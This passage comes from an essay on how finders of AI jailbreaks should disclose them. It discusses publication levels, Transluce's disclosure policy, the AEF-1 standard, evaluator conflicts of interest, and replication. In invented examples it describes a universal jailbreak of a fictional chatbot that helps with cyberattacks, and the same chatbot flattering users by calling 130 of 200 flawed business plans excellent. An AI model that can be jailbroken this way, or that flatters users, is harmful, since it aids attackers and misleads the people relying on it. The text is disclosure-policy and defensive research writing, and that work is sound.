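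Outside researchers should decide what counts as serious misuse before anyone sees the results, because a developer that requires permanent NDAs has an interest in showing that write-ups are dangerous, and finders who build their reputations on write-ups have an interest in showing the opposite. The published report would need only counts and dates, which attackers couldn't use.

Logs can't cover models that people run on their own computers. Researchers could borrow the honeypot method and offer a decoy chatbot that looks like an unprotected copy of a released model but contains no dangerous information. They could count how many visitors tried a jailbreak before and after its publication. Like the honeypots of 2002, the decoy would attract mostly casual visitors, and it would miss a careful terrorist who used a downloaded model.

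## Deciding how much detail to publish

Until somebody runs experiments like these, finders must decide what to publish without knowing how much misuse it will cause. When the embargo on the library jailbreak ends, the finder could publish anything from a one-line notice to a program that writes new jailbreaks.

| What the finder publishes | Defenders gain | Other researchers gain | Customers gain | Attackers gain |
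|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a flaw existed | A reminder to retest | Almost nothing they can check | A sign that safeguards failed | Almost nothing |
| Class and affected models | A reason to ask for the details | Data for counting flaws by type | The names of the weak products | A hint about where to look |
| Redacted results | A success rate to reduce | A comparison they can't rerun | A measure of how weak each product is | A better choice of target |
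| General description | Ideas for classifiers and tests | Enough to try their own version | Little more | A starting point, if they are skilled |
| Working prompts | Ready-made tests | Exact replication | Little more | A jailbreak anyone can copy |
| Automated tool | Tests on a large scale | Replication on new models | Little more | New jailbreaks after developers block the old ones |

The first three levels give customers nearly everything they can use. A library choosing a chatbot needs to know that Cedar's gives away the ending in 30% of attempts, but has no use for the sentence that causes this. The last three levels mainly help people who build, study or attack models.

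A bare notice is right when even naming the type of technique would help attackers, for example because the jailbreak works on downloaded models that nobody can fix. If naming the type is safe, the finder should add it and the affected models to the notice, particularly when customers still use a vulnerable model. Report R0067 (AVID, 2026), for example, gives a jailbreak's category, a severity level of "Significant Risk" and a list of affected models from at least six developers.

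Redacted results are worth publishing when the numbers would change somebody's decision. Davies, for instance, reported that testers needed 5 hours to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes to defeat those against other harmful content. These times show a government where safeguards are weakest without revealing how to defeat them.

Barton-Cooper disclosed slightly more about a universal jailbreak found in September 2025, publishing its success rates on 23 models and naming the known techniques it combined, but not the prompt or how the techniques fitted together. Barton-Cooper worried that even the success rates might direct attackers to the models that are easiest to jailbreak. They might, but an attacker can already try several chatbots in an afternoon, while few customers could test 23 models themselves.

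A general description is justified once the developers have a fix and other people could learn something from the technique. But a reader might be able to reconstruct the prompt from it. The finder can check this by giving the draft and access to a good AI model to a skilled colleague who hasn't seen the jailbreak, and asking them to produce a working version. If the colleague succeeds within a day, the draft is too detailed.

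Publishing working prompts needs a stronger justification. It is reasonable if the possible harm is trivial, the prompt is already widely available, or every affected developer has fixed the jailbreak and no vulnerable copies remain in use. Publishing an automated tool needs the strongest justification, because someone with software like FAR.AI's could find another jailbreak after the first is fixed. It usually makes more sense to give such a tool to developers and trusted testers than to post it.

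### Severity, dates and detail

People who find software flaws usually make fewer distinctions. On 13 November 2026, Google Project Zero dropped its 90+30 policy. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explains that the team now publishes each vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The extra 30 days for installing patches no longer served their purpose because attackers with AI tools can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

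Silvanovich rejects severity as a basis for disclosure decisions because it affects how much damage attackers can do with a flaw, but not how likely they are to discover it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published three days later, does base disclosure timelines for software flaws on severity, with 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 days for everything else.

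The severity of a jailbreak seems a better guide to how much detail to publish than to when to publish it. A jailbreak that produces nerve agent instructions and one that produces insults could both get a public notice on day 60. The finder could then publish the prompt for the insults and keep the other one private permanently. Developers could no longer use the danger of a prompt as a reason to hide that the flaw exists.

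### Transluce's procedure

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has a written procedure for these decisions. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, divides findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three further conditions:

- It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
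- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Ordinary software flaws qualify, as do a "small minority" of weaknesses in safeguards, including universal jailbreaks. Most other problems with models' behaviour and safeguards count as behavioural flaws, which would include many narrow jailbreaks.

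Transluce generally tells the affected developers about a security vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days if the system is publicly available. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. It may also warn companies that host the affected system and other developers whose models could be vulnerable. Transluce has no set notice period for behavioural flaws. It instead considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it during a reasonable delay, and whether secrecy during that delay would help or harm the public.

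The policy has five exceptions:

- **Dangerous information.** Transluce may withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially if nobody can patch the system.
- **Future testing.** It may keep back some attack prompts so that it can check the fix.
- **Uncooperative developers.** It may give no advance notice to a developer that offers no safe harbour or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
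- **Binding agreements.** A confidentiality agreement may prevent it from following the policy.
- **Privacy.** It may remove personal information.

The third exception gives developers a reason to offer safe harbour, but the public could suffer if Transluce announced a serious jailbreak before the developer knew about it. Publishing a notice that leaves out the technique would be the safest way to use this exception. When a confidentiality agreement applies, Transluce promises to follow the spirit of its policy, but readers can't check whether it has done so unless it discloses the terms.

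### What AEF-1 requires

Transluce designed its disclosure policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test AI. According to Transluce, 5.4 requires evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover. Two evaluators could presumably set very different deadlines and both comply. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, also bases its practices on AEF-1 and says they go further than the standard.

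The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies to let evaluators keep full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings and access. If companies accept this, evaluators will choose how much detail to publish, and their own interests will matter more.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 handles those interests badly. AEF-1's employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses people who left recently or have a job offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks about the previous 48 months. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is a Transluce report on chatbots and mental health, which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o and had a co-author who had previously consulted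 for OpenAI. Readers should know about that consulting, though it doesn't show that the report was biased.

AEF-1 also bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. It doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so, though it does require disclosure of a competitor's shareholding. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an assessor in November 2026 and in which Anthropic had invested in 2025. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. But a rival that did control an evaluator could push it to publish the level of detail most damaging to the developer, and the write-up would still look independent.

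### Two invented findings

Suppose an evaluator following Transluce's policy finds a universal jailbreak that gets a chatbot from Hazel, an invented company, to help with cyberattacks. The policy counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities. The evaluator tells Hazel on 1 March, so the normal limit for publication is 30 April. The jailbreak also seems likely to work on a model from another invented company, Juniper, so the evaluator warns Juniper the same day. The policy allows this second warning but doesn't require it.

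The evaluator has 40 versions of the prompt, and it gives Hazel 30 and keeps 10 to check the fix. In April, Hazel reports that it has blocked all 30, but 7 of the other 10 still work. Hazel has probably blocked particular wordings rather than the technique. It asks for another two weeks and shows the evaluator a new classifier that it is testing. This is a good-faith effort, so the evaluator can agree to wait until 14 May.

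By then all 40 versions fail on Hazel's chatbot. But Juniper has released its model's weights, and the jailbreak works on copies that Juniper can't recall. The evaluator therefore publishes the class of jailbreak, the affected models, the dates and the success rates, but withholds the prompts and the description of the technique. Under a strict reading of the condition that a feasible fix must exist, the same jailbreak might count as a behavioural flaw on Juniper's model. That would be strange, because the lack of a fix makes the jailbreak more dangerous.

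The second finding is that Hazel's chatbot flatters users, a tendency known as sycophancy. When the evaluator submits 200 business plans with obvious faults, the chatbot calls 130 of them excellent. The policy lists sycophancy as a behavioural flaw, so the evaluator has to use its judgement. Hazel has no quick fix, an attacker gains nothing from the results, and users who know about the problem can be more sceptical of praise, so the evaluator should publish immediately and include complete examples.

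The evaluator might still keep 100 of the 200 plans private. If Hazel trained its next model on all of them, the model could learn to criticize those plans while still flattering users about other plans. The evaluator would also have to remove personal details from any published plans written by real users.

The category alone doesn't always determine how much detail to publish. Transluce also classes the sexual grooming of minors as a behavioural flaw, and a working example could help an abuser. The exception for dangerous information would still allow Transluce to withhold the example.

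### Pliny the Liberator's withheld technique

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who has often published working prompts, decided in July 2026 to withhold a technique said to work on all major models. One stated reason was the risk of model bans. The US government had forced Fable 5 offline the month before, so publishing a jailbreak of every leading model might have led to ordinary users losing access to far more than one product.

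Withholding the technique only partly addresses this concern about how officials might react. Amazon had kept its Fable 5 finding private too, and officials still acted. An announcement that every major model is vulnerable could alarm them even if the prompt isn't published. They also can't establish that the technique is minor if they can't see it.

Pliny's record makes the claim more believable, but it doesn't show how dangerous the answers were or how often the technique worked. Someone else may also find the technique, since Pliny and Barton-Cooper had earlier developed similar jailbreaks independently. Nothing public appears to show whether Pliny gave the July technique to developers, or whether any of them had fixed it by early December. A short notice saying which companies Pliny had told and when would have answered the first question without helping attackers.

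### Withholding and replication

Withholding the prompt prevents other researchers from repeating the test, so they can't tell whether the finder counted vague answers as successes, used an outdated model or was lucky. If nobody can check a result, developers may dismiss it and the finder can exaggerate it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public gets the purpose of the test, the model's version and settings, the scoring method and the margin of error, but nothing that would help someone misuse a model. Developers and trusted government institutes can get the method itself over a secure channel. The guidance makes openness the default but warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give attackers step-by-step instructions.

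Barton-Cooper lets AI safety institutes and affected developers request a fuller account by giving their name, organisation and intended use. This is a sensible compromise, but it leaves one finder to decide whom to trust, and academics outside those organisations may not qualify.

The choice of reviewer can also affect what the public believes. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic chose the outside expert who read Amazon's paper. It would be better if a coordinator such as CERT/CC chose at least one reviewer. That reviewer could publish the number of attempts and successes, and say whether the model's answers were as dangerous as the finder claimed.

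Finders can also prove that they haven't changed the prompt since their tests by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one letter of the prompt produces a different hash, so a reviewer who receives the file months later can recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one. The finder should add some random text to the file before computing the hash, or an attacker could guess a short prompt and use the hash to confirm the guess.

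Researchers can sometimes check a study's conclusion without its jailbreak prompt. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak failed on recent Claude models but got Gemini 3.1 Pro to fully answer between a quarter and a third of the requests, depending on the settings. FAR.AI used different jailbreaks and also found Claude much harder to break than Gemini. But their results differed on Grok 4.5. It answered only one of Barton-Cooper's requests, while FAR.AI found dozens of universal jailbreaks for it. SpaceXAI may have blocked Barton-Cooper's particular prompt. Only people who have the prompt can investigate that, so some replication requires vetted access to it.

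### A checklist for judging a write-up

A reader who can't see the prompt can still judge whether the finder handled the jailbreak responsibly. The answers in the table are for the invented jailbreak of Hazel's chatbot.

| Question | A good answer | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Who was told? | Hazel and Juniper, by name | "The relevant companies" |
| When? | Both on 1 March; publication on 14 May | No dates, or a warning the day before publication |
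| What was fixed? | All 40 versions fail on Hazel's chatbot; Juniper's released copies remain vulnerable | "Resolved", with no test results |
| What was left out? | The prompts and the description of the technique | No sign that anything is missing |
| Why? | The jailbreak still works on copies that nobody can recall | "Security reasons", or a contract the write-up doesn't mention |
| Who checked it? | A reviewer chosen by a coordinator, with the number of attempts and successes | Only the finder or the developer |
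| Who stands to gain? | Funding, shareholdings, job offers and work for any affected company or its rivals in the past four years | Only a statement that the finder is independent |
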